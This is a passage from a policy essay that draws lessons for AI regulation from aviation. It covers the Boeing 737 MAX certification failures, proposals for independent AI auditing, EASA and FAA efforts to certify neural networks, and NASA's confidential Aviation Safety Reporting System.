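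Under delegation, therefore, the representatives had the relevant knowledge but no duty to share it with the regulator. They also had reasons to stay quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff warned that the agency was moving its engineers from early involvement to later audits, which were unlikely to catch unsafe features. They added that a company under financial pressure would not always make the right finding about its own product.

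### The 2020 reform and the return of delegation

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions correspond closely to the failures in the MAX case:

| Failure in the MAX case | Change in the 2020 law |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not pass on the ten-second result | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command |
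| The FAA delegated work that rested on untested assumptions about pilots | The FAA must check such assumptions before it delegates findings on new, critical features |
| Boeing chose its own representatives | The FAA must approve each representative |
| Managers stood between representatives and the FAA | Companies may not interfere with representatives or stop them from talking to the FAA |

The law kept delegation but made it riskier for a manufacturer to withhold information, and it let representatives contact the regulator directly. It also required modern cockpit alerting systems on aircraft that the FAA certified after December 2022. Even after 346 deaths in MAX crashes, Congress exempted two more versions of the MAX because Boeing had not finished certifying them by then, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet.

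The FAA also took back some inspection work. From November 2019 its own staff issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX, and from 2022 they did the same for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA then limited how many MAXs Boeing could build.

The FAA has since begun to return some authority to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, and in late September it let Boeing resume issuing some certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to restore trust, because the FAA can compare the aircraft that Boeing approves with those it inspects itself. But these inspections check whether each aircraft matches the approved design, so they would not have revealed the fault in MCAS, which was in the design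 itself.

### China first, the United States last

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

Regulators usually follow the regulator of the country that certified an aircraft. But China was the first to ground the MAX, on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA told other regulators the same day that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. The EU grounded it on the 12th and Canada on the morning of the 13th. The FAA followed that afternoon, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France rather than the United States for analysis.

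| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Approved its return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The FAA invited foreign regulators to help examine what had gone wrong. The resulting panel included officials from China, the EU, Canada and Indonesia as well as the FAA and NASA (Bellamy, 2019). AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's report a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy" among the world's regulators.

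The FAA (2021) later summarised its review of the aircraft and listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, does nothing if they disagree substantially, and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Pilots must also train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

EASA told the FAA in April 2019 that it would approve these changes itself, rather than rely on the FAA's approval, and carry out a wider review of the flight controls. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. Unlike the FAA, the EU and Canada let crews switch off a false stall alarm that had distracted the pilots in both crashes. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA's approval, though poor relations with the United States may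 explain part of that delay.

Mutual recognition therefore failed in two ways. Foreign regulators had relied largely on the FAA's certification of the MAX, so they missed the same fault. Once they stopped trusting the FAA, they had to repeat much of its work, and only a few had the staff to do so. Smaller countries could close their airspace within hours, but then had to wait for a larger authority to judge whether the aircraft was safe.

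Article 33 of the Chicago Convention offers little help in a case like the 737 MAX, because American rules met ICAO's minimum standards. A review the FAA drafted after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no breach of the regulations. An ICAO auditor would have found good laws, qualified engineers and detailed procedures at the FAA. An international AI body that certified states could likewise approve a well-regarded national regulator that had become too dependent on its largest developer.

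### Whether certified software has caused a crash

MCAS received a false angle-of-attack reading and moved the stabiliser, as its detailed specification required. The two accidents are therefore not evidence against the claim, repeated by Levy and Perl, that certified software has never caused a crash.

But Boeing's broader design requirements prohibited MCAS from interfering with recovery from a dive or having any "objectionable interaction" with the pilots' control of the aircraft. The House committee found that MCAS violated both requirements in the two crashes. The program matched a detailed specification that did not achieve what Boeing had set out to do. Tests could not expose this conflict as long as Boeing assumed that pilots would intervene within four seconds.

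A second piece of software on the MAX did not match the approved design. It was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing's supplier had linked the warning to an optional display, so the warning did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing missed the error in 2015 tests and found it in August 2017. It then planned to delay the correction until 2020, and one of its representatives agreed.

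The missing warning did not cause either crash, since a working warning could not have stopped MCAS. But it might have led Lion Air's mechanics to the faulty sensor the night before the first crash.

AI evaluators can also miss faults that arise between components, because they often test a model apart from the product that contains it. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) open *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* with the MAX as an example of parts that fail in combination. They screened 4,259 documents on AI audits and found only 58 that made the interaction between parts central to the audit. They also cite research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% the full system. A medical model might score well when tested alone and still do harm if the hospital's software gives it the wrong patient's records and a tired doctor trusts the answer.

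### Who pays the AI auditor, and what the auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent private auditors verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims, so that companies don't assess their own work, as Boeing's representatives in effect did. But an outside auditor may also hesitate to criticise a company that can replace it the next year.

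Their remedies include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose each company's auditor and pay the auditor from that fund. The industry would still fund the auditors, but no company could dismiss one for an unwelcome report.

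Another proposal is to create a body that audits the auditors. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. The timetable for the White House Accord does not mention such a body.

Independent auditors are of little use without access to the relevant information. The FAA's engineers were independent of Boeing, but they never saw the ten-second result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see a model's internals, how the company trained the model, how the company divides its computing power, and its records of safety decisions. Auditors should also be able to interview staff. An interview with the Boeing engineer who asked about the single sensor might have changed what happened with the MAX.

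They describe four levels of assurance. The first, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on information from the company. The second gives auditors more access and covers risks across the whole company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. For now, even a good AI auditor could miss something a developer was determined to hide.

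They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. This would deal with changes like the one Boeing made to MCAS in 2016, when part of the FAA kept relying on a description of the weaker version. An AI company can make a comparable change in an afternoon, so automatic expiry is probably even more necessary for AI than for aircraft.

The proposal is weaker on how problems reach regulators. Auditors would give their full reports to a company's board and executives, but to regulators only "in some cases". Boeing's representatives also raised their concerns inside the company, where colleagues played them down. An AI auditor who finds a serious danger should have a legal duty to tell the regulator directly, and should be protected from retaliation by the company.

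### How much reliance is unavoidable

The case for delegation still holds after the MAX crashes. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death, under the same system that the House committee condemns. To replace Boeing's 1,500 representatives, the FAA would have had to hire hundreds of engineers who already understood Boeing's aircraft, and most such engineers work for Boeing. The representatives also spotted faults that an outside inspector with less time might well have missed.

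AI regulators depend on developers at least as much as aviation regulators depend on manufacturers. The people who best understand a new model usually work for the company that trained it, and they can start testing it months before anyone else. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise and speed needed, which is one reason they favour private auditors. A regulator that refused all evidence from developers would know less about their models, and might approve them more slowly without making them safer.

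The FAA originally planned to delegate familiar work and handle new or dangerous features itself. That plan was good, but the agency did not stick to it. It is harder to apply to frontier AI because so little of the work is familiar. A regulator could reasonably let a developer run standard tests, then repeat a sample itself to check the results. It should not let the developer alone judge how severe a new danger is or how quickly people will notice when something goes wrong, because Boeing made its worst mistakes on those two questions.

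## How aviation regulators are trying to certify neural networks

Aviation manufacturers want to use neural networks to recognise runways in camera images, choose efficient flight paths and warn of collisions. The FAA and EASA must decide what evidence would show that such a network is safe. They have made progress with networks that give pilots minor advice, but have not yet agreed on a method for networks whose mistakes could destroy an aircraft.

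### Where the trace breaks

DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and then to the tests that check it. This does not work for a neural network, which computes its answers using numbers called weights, because no engineer chooses the weights or writes requirements for them. Instead, a computer adjusts them a little at a time during training until the network's answers match a large set of examples.

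The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, explains why engineers cannot fully trace a neural network back to the aircraft's requirements. They can check the ordinary software that performs the calculations against the network's definition, but they cannot show that the network itself follows from those requirements. For example, when a network has to find a runway in light rain, thousands of weights contribute to its answer. The same weights also help it find runways in fog, so engineers cannot point to the part that handles rain.

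Other routine checks also work less well for neural networks. Coverage scores prove as little about these networks as they do about language models, and safety engineers may be unable to anticipate a network's odd behaviour. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that converting a network trained on powerful computers to run on small ones in the aircraft can subtly change its outputs.

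### EASA's levels and its draft rules

EASA's main approach is "learning assurance", which means checking the data and the training as carefully as engineers check conventional code. The applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate and shows that the training examples cover them. It then tests the trained network on separate data, and again after moving it to the aircraft's computer. The applicant must also keep records that let an auditor trace each version of the network to the data and training run that produced it. These records help investigators find the cause of a fault, but they don't explain why the network gives a particular answer.

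EASA also wants applicants to quantify how much worse the network might perform on inputs it has never seen. This is hard because existing statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 0 systems analyse information in the background, and Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems act by themselves under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit program that helps crews compare options, might be Level 1. It was among ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

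These levels are separate from DO-178C's software levels A to E. A system that only advises the pilot may still need very strict checks if the pilot has no time to question its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for now, EASA will not accept neural networks at software levels A or B, where a failure could kill people. EASA also requires supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples with known answers, and requires training to end before the network goes into service.

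### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of a general framework. It expects to keep its existing rules, which require a system to do its job and limit the harm from failures, but to change the evidence it accepts. The agency and each applicant agree on this evidence in a document called an issue paper. The FAA plans to turn the results into general guidance later.

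The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A company can test a learned network before approval and retest each new version. It can't do this for a network that continues to change after approval, so the FAA has made learning AI a lower priority and treats it as a research topic.

An early test involved a neural network from Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, that suggests the best cruising altitude. It replaces a conventional program that needed much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose a function at software level D because a pilot can ignore a poor suggestion with little harm. Collins described the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how the company could show compliance. Cofer, one of the three people who report this success, works for Collins. The agreement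 is still useful evidence that existing rules can accommodate a neural network, but it settles what Collins must prove and does not by itself approve the equipment.

In 2024 the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for safety-critical learned networks in three to five years, which would mean 2027 to 2029.

### What is in force in December 2026

Neither regulator has a binding rule written specifically for machine learning in aircraft. The general airworthiness rules apply, and most of the new documents are plans, guidance or drafts.

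| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law since August 2024, with obligations phased in; aviation is to follow through EASA's own rules |
| EASA AI Roadmap 2.0 | Published May 2023; a plan |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024; guidance for Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of June 2026; adds Level 3 |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Draft of November 2025; in September 2026 EASA had yet to answer the comments |
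| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024; a plan |
| Joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft |

EASA's proposed rules set general requirements for AI that assists or works with people, and a second proposal will apply them to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) took comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August. That draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and flights where the responsible person may be remote or absent.

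The joint standard matters most for helping countries recognise each other's certifications. Both regulators accept DO-178C because an international committee wrote it, and manufacturers hope they will accept ED-324 for machine learning for the same reason. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed the committee that is writing ED-324. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only software levels C and D.

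The regulators also want different things from it. EASA worries that it will arrive too late to support the new EU rules. The FAA objects that it focuses on how developers build a network, and wants more evidence about the finished product, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA has a good point, because a developer can follow every step carefully and still produce a bad network. But tests of the finished network will miss conditions that nobody thought to include, so a regulator needs the training records as well.

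ICAO has so far mostly hosted or supported discussions of AI in aviation. It held a webinar on AI in March 2023 and another on AI governance in March 2024, where EASA's AI programme manager was among the speakers. It also supported a conference in Antalya, hosted by Turkey's regulator, where more than 200 aviation leaders discussed common rules, among other topics. ICAO reports that its Secretary General called AI and data analysis "fundamental enablers" of its plans up to 2050. These events did not set technical standards. EASA, the FAA and the industry committee, which have the specialists, are doing the detailed work. An international AI body would probably also have to wait for a few expert regulators to work out a method before it could ask every state to apply one.

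### A neural network for avoiding collisions

TCAS II is a system that tells an airliner's pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is its intended successor. ACAS X's designers describe each encounter by a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction and the time until the two are closest. A computer calculates a score, Q(s, a), in advance for giving each instruction a in each situation s. In flight, the system looks up the situation and gives the instruction with the highest score.

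The resulting tables are too large for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw tables at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space. The networks replace only the stored tables, not the pilot or the method that calculated the scores.

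A network that reproduces the table imperfectly could tell a pilot to turn towards the other aircraft. To prevent this, developers add a safety net. They run the finished network on every situation in the table and save the correct instruction wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no match.

The network's only purpose is to memorise the table, so it can be tested on the examples it learned from. This is normally bad practice, because a network may have memorised those examples without learning anything general.

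Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. HCAS, which gives pilots turn instructions, uses 40 small networks, each covering 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 relative headings, or 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 situations. VCAS, which gives climb and descent instructions, uses nine networks, each covering about 4 million situations. They compared networks of different sizes and designs, trained each one five times, and kept the best. The number of corrections below is calculated from their accuracy figures.

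| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct on its own | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections needed | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the corrections, both systems give the right instruction in every listed situation. They answer in under a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and ACAS X needs an answer only once a second. The method also avoids EASA's difficult question about unseen inputs, because the developers have checked every input the network will receive. Even a poor network would pass, but with more corrections.

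### What the safety net leaves unproved

The guarantee covers only the situations in the table. A real encounter usually falls between them, and the system rounds it to the nearest one. If the 41 directions are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so HCAS would treat an aircraft 4 degrees to the right as if it were straight ahead. The original tables blend the scores of neighbouring situations instead of rounding. An earlier safety net, from 2021, came with a proof of agreement across continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and the moment of closest approach.

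HCAS and VCAS are also much simpler than the real ACAS X. HCAS assumes both aircraft fly at about 118 knots (200 feet per second), whereas the official standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full version for drones would contain about 1.2 billion situations, and they expect its safety net to be considerably larger than theirs.

The memory saving is less impressive than it looks, because the 4 GiB figure is for a fuller system than HCAS and VCAS, the two that Christensen and colleagues built. These two need only one instruction per situation, which fits in a single byte. A plain list of instructions in a fixed order would give the same answers and take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the versions with networks. The researchers think a tighter format could cut the network version of VCAS to about 20 MiB, modestly smaller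 than the plain list.

In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe results should not be the main system. For HCAS, there is no good reason. At full size there may be one, since storing 1.2 billion one-byte instructions would take more than twice the memory of that flight computer. But this study doesn't show whether a full-size network and its corrections would fit either.

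The safety net also shows only that the system agrees with the table, not that the table gives good advice. MCAS also met its detailed specification but was still unsafe. A wrong instruction from ACAS X could be catastrophic, so the network would probably fall into the software levels that EASA does not yet accept. Christensen and colleagues make a good case that their method meets EASA's objectives, but EASA would still have to agree.

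### What carries over to general-purpose models

Checking every input will not work for a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (units of text) has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens, compared with 36.5 million situations for VCAS. Most prompts also have no agreed right answer to store.

A chatbot that answers any question has no conventional program to fall back on, but a fallback can still help when a company gives a general model a narrow job. If a hospital uses a general model to suggest drug doses, a conventional program can reject any dose outside the approved range. That program is simple enough to certify in the ordinary way, although it would miss a wrong dose within the range.

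The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI is harder to apply to language models. A model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, so it looks like learned AI. But an AI agent may keep notes from earlier tasks or gain access to new tools, which can change its behaviour even if the weights stay the same. A regulator would need to approve the whole system and decide which changes require a new test.

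EASA offers a more practical rule for AI tools used by aviation companies. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. If people rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs approval to a standard that depends on the risk. For example, a language model that drafts software tests might not need approval if an engineer reviews every test. This rule suits general-purpose models well, provided that engineers keep checking carefully even after many good drafts.

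Aviation regulators can also let companies try a new technology in small drones or minor cockpit functions before using it for anything critical. The developer of a general-purpose model can't easily do the same, because customers may use the model for advertising and for hospital software on the day of its release. A regulator could approve the hospital software separately, starting by asking what the system is for and what nobody should use it for, the first questions EASA suggests asking any applicant. Separate approval would not cover people who use the model directly to plan a cyberattack, since they will not apply for it.

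## The US Aviation Safety Reporting System and what makes pilots use it

Certification addresses dangers that engineers and regulators can foresee. Pilots, controllers and mechanics find others during ordinary flights, often by making a mistake that happens to do no harm. Since 1976 they have been able to report such mistakes confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA.

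### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 miles away. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once, but the minimum altitude for that part of the route was 3,400 feet. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport and all 92 people on board died, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*.

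Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United through its new internal reporting programme, and the airline warned its own pilots. But NASA's *ASRS* explains that airlines had no way of sharing such warnings with one another, so TWA did not receive this one.

However, the FAA already knew about the underlying confusion, because TWA had written to it in July 1970 to warn that pilots and controllers might understand such clearances differently. The NTSB later listed the FAA's failure to resolve the problem in time as one of the factors that contributed to the crash. A national reporting system could have warned TWA's pilots, but it would not by itself have made the FAA act on a warning.

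### Why NASA runs the scheme

The FAA first tried to run a reporting scheme itself. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), one report filed within five days protected everyone involved in a violation from disciplinary action, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

These terms were generous, but the reports went to FAA headquarters. The form asked for a name and a signature, and the FAA promised anonymity only on request and as far as the law allowed. In effect, the FAA was asking pilots to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Many in aviation distrusted the arrangement, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while director of ASRS.

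The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect and analyse the reports. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and it wanted the reports for its own research on human error. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

The FAA still funds the scheme, so its independence depends mainly on NASA's control of reporters' names. NASA also bars ASRS staff from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. Unions and other aviation groups advised on the design from the start and recommended the scheme to their members, which probably won pilots' trust as much as any written promise did.

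### From the cockpit to the database

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to descend to 11,000 feet, and the first officer mishears this as 10,000. The controller notices and corrects the error, and no other aircraft is nearby. That evening the first officer fills in an ASRS form online. In the top part, called the identity strip, she enters her name, address and telephone number, and the date and type of event. Below it she describes what happened and what she thinks caused it.

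Two analysts read her report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Most analysts are active or retired pilots, controllers or mechanics. They check whether the report reveals an urgent hazard and whether it describes an accident or a crime, in which case it would lose its confidentiality. If the captain has also reported the event, they combine the two accounts in one record. One of them may phone the first officer to ask, for example, whether another flight on the frequency had a similar call sign.

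NASA then stamps the identity strip with the date and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy, so it can no longer tell the FAA who she is. The analysts also remove the names of people and companies from her account, make the date and time less precise, and destroy the original. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached the scheme's confidentiality.

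NASA records the basic category of every report but analyses only some in full. For these, analysts note what contributed to the mistake and what stopped it from becoming an accident, then add the result to a database that anyone can search. Excerpts may also appear in CALLBACK, a monthly bulletin that readers open more than 1.5 million times a year. Reynard thought this feedback was essential because people stop reporting if they never see their reports used.

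When a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert to the responsible organisation. In 2023, for example, it passed on a warning about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA cannot order such a change, and its analysts are not allowed to check a report with other witnesses, so each alert describes an alleged hazard for someone else to investigate.

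Because ASRS removes company names, it is also of little use for exposing a dangerous airline. Hooey (2021), a later director of the scheme, states in her slides, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, that it is neither a whistleblowing system nor a means of holding people to account.

### What the immunity covers

The FAA makes two promises to a pilot who files an ASRS report. It will not use the report against the pilot, and it will waive certain penalties if the pilot meets four conditions. These promises are narrower than the general immunity that people often believe a report provides.

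Federal regulations bar the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. In those cases NASA passes the report to the authorities with the names still on it. The FAA can still open a case about a mistake using evidence from another source, such as a controller's radar.

The penalty waiver then becomes important. It is a matter of FAA policy, and the circular that describes it does not have the force of law. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

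- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct showing that the pilot lacks the necessary qualifications or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in any enforcement action during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

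In the earlier example, the FAA might hear about the altitude error from the control centre. The first officer would show her stamped strip, and the agency could record a violation but would not fine or suspend her. If she made another mistake three years later, she could report it in confidence but could not get a second waiver. If she had descended early on purpose to save time, she would get no waiver, although the FAA still could not use her report as evidence.

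Even a pilot who meets every condition has limited protection. The waiver covers fines and suspensions, but does not mention the permanent loss of a certificate. It also applies only to FAA penalties, so it would not stop an airline from dismissing the pilot, or a passenger from suing. Air traffic controllers come under a separate scheme with its own terms.

The ten-day limit gives pilots a strong reason to report quickly, because filing takes little time and a pilot who waits to see whether the FAA has noticed a mistake may miss the deadline. This reason is strongest for mistakes the FAA is likely to discover anyway. A pilot gains little from the waiver when nobody else saw the mistake, so the main reason to report it has to be to warn others.

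The waiver therefore probably matters less than confidentiality. The FAA narrowed the waiver in July 1979, after a dispute over whether pilots should have one at all. The number of reports kept growing anyway. Reynard thought a similar scheme might succeed without a waiver, but not without a ban on using reports against the people who wrote them.

### Other sources of safety information

ASRS collects what people choose to tell it. Regulators, airlines and investigators use three other channels, which do different jobs:

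| Channel | How the information arrives | Flight recorder data | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | People volunteer an account | No | Understanding why someone made a mistake |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Staff must report listed events | Not usually | Making sure the authorities hear about certain events |
| Pooled airline data | Airlines share recordings of routine flights and reports from crews | Yes | Finding patterns across many flights |
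| Accident investigation | Investigators gather evidence after an accident or serious incident | Yes | Establishing what caused one event |

A report to NASA does not satisfy a duty to report the same event elsewhere. European law requires many more people to report than American law does. Compulsory schemes may produce more reports, but Reynard argued that people who have to report are more likely to write superficial reports, particularly if they don't know how the authorities will use them.

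Airlines monitor routine flights by downloading measurements such as speed and altitude from the flight recorders and looking for events like an unusually steep approach. Many also run their own confidential reporting schemes for crews with the FAA and the pilots' unions. These schemes can lead to quick changes within an airline, but NASA warns that a company may be tempted to suppress information that would embarrass it or help a competitor. US airlines now pool much of this material through an FAA programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), so that a problem at one airline can alert the others.

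Accident investigators follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which says that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts may still assign blame or liability, but ICAO wants their proceedings kept separate. It also asks states not to release cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for purposes other than the investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the damage to future investigations. Witnesses may say very little if they expect their statements to be used in a prosecution.

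Flight recorders belong with airline data and accident investigation because they record whether or not anyone notices a problem or wants to report it. A recording would also identify the flight, and therefore the crew, which would defeat the purpose of ASRS.

One example is the January 2025 collision near Washington, in which an Army helicopter hit an airliner. The helicopter's voice recorder showed that someone on board had pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, blocking most of the controller's instruction to pass behind the airliner. The NTSB concluded that the crew did not receive the instruction, according to the analysis its chair sent to Congress (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Even if the crew had survived, they could not have reported this, because they did not know they had missed anything.

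### The evidence for ASRS and for pooled data

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and usually receives over 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, when slightly fewer reports came in, 53% were from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 3% from controllers. These figures show that many people are willing to report, although they partly reflect the airlines' own reporting programs, which send copies of their reports to NASA.

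People who report to ASRS are also fairly candid. Reynard found admissions of human error in more than 70% of reports. Crash investigators, by contrast, have fewer cases to study, the pilots are often dead, and survivors may fear a lawsuit.

NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The small corrections that follow these alerts are ASRS's easiest achievements to verify. After one alert, for example, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct them. NASA also credits ASRS with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, and on training that teaches crews to work together and question each other's decisions. These claims are plausible, but regulators might well have made the same changes without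 ASRS.

Reynard acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented, and says only that it is reasonable to assume the scheme has saved lives. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA credits this equipment and its successors with helping to cut the rate of such crashes from one in 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million, but there is no comparable figure for ASRS.

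The results of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which dates from 1997, are easier to measure. Its members study accidents and pooled data, estimate how much each remedy would reduce the risk, and agree to adopt the best ones. The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work.

That is a large improvement, but it is uncertain how much of it the team caused. One of the team's first measures was to promote better ground-warning equipment, which manufacturers had already developed. Pooled data probably helped airlines decide what to do first, and the voluntary agreements spread good ideas faster than new rules would have. Airlines that couldn't afford the equipment would have gained much less from the data.

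### Why reports cannot give an accident rate

The number of voluntary reports depends on how many events occur and on how many people decide to report them:

reports = events × share reported

NASA cannot work out how many errors pilots make from the number of reports it receives, because it does not know what share of errors they report. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in one year and report 10% of them. The next year they make only 800, but a publicity campaign raises the share they report to 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 160, although errors have fallen.

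Changes in traffic also make report counts hard to interpret. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's flying. This 39% fall does not show whether each flight became safer. The public database is even harder to interpret, because NASA's analysts choose which reports go into it.

NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. Charles Billings, one of the scheme's founders, thought its value came from studying the stories carefully rather than counting them. A single well-written report can explain how a chart misleads pilots. To find out how often this happens, an airline needs recordings or radar data from every flight, including those where nobody noticed a problem.

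### The close calls before the 2025 Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. The helicopter was following a published route beside the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. It was at about 278 feet, above the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, but even a helicopter at 200 feet, directly over the river's eastern shore, would have been only about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

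Many people had reported close calls at the airport. Good Morning America found ASRS reports by crews who had been surprised by helicopters, and one captain had called it "probably the most dangerous airport in the United States". Automated systems had recorded far more encounters than anyone reported:

| Source | What it counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| FAA database of near midair collisions | Reports at the airport since 1987 | 30 in about 38 years |
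| Airline pilots' reports to their companies | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes, 2020–2024 | About 18 a year |
| Radar data | Helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of airplanes, 2018–2025 | 5.6 a month |
| Automated risk-detection system | Helicopters and airplanes within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, 2021–2024 | 390 a month |

The FAA database figure comes from Michigan Public (2025), and the others come from the NTSB's analysis. The sources use different definitions, so the table does not show exactly what share of events pilots reported. But anyone using only the FAA database would have seen less than one near miss a year.

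The automated data also made it possible to calculate a rate. FlightGlobal reported 15,214 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, and The Daily Beast gave 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings for the same period. That is one encounter for every 62 take-offs or landings. Most of these encounters were not near collisions, but the rate showed how heavily the airport relied on pilots to see and avoid one another.

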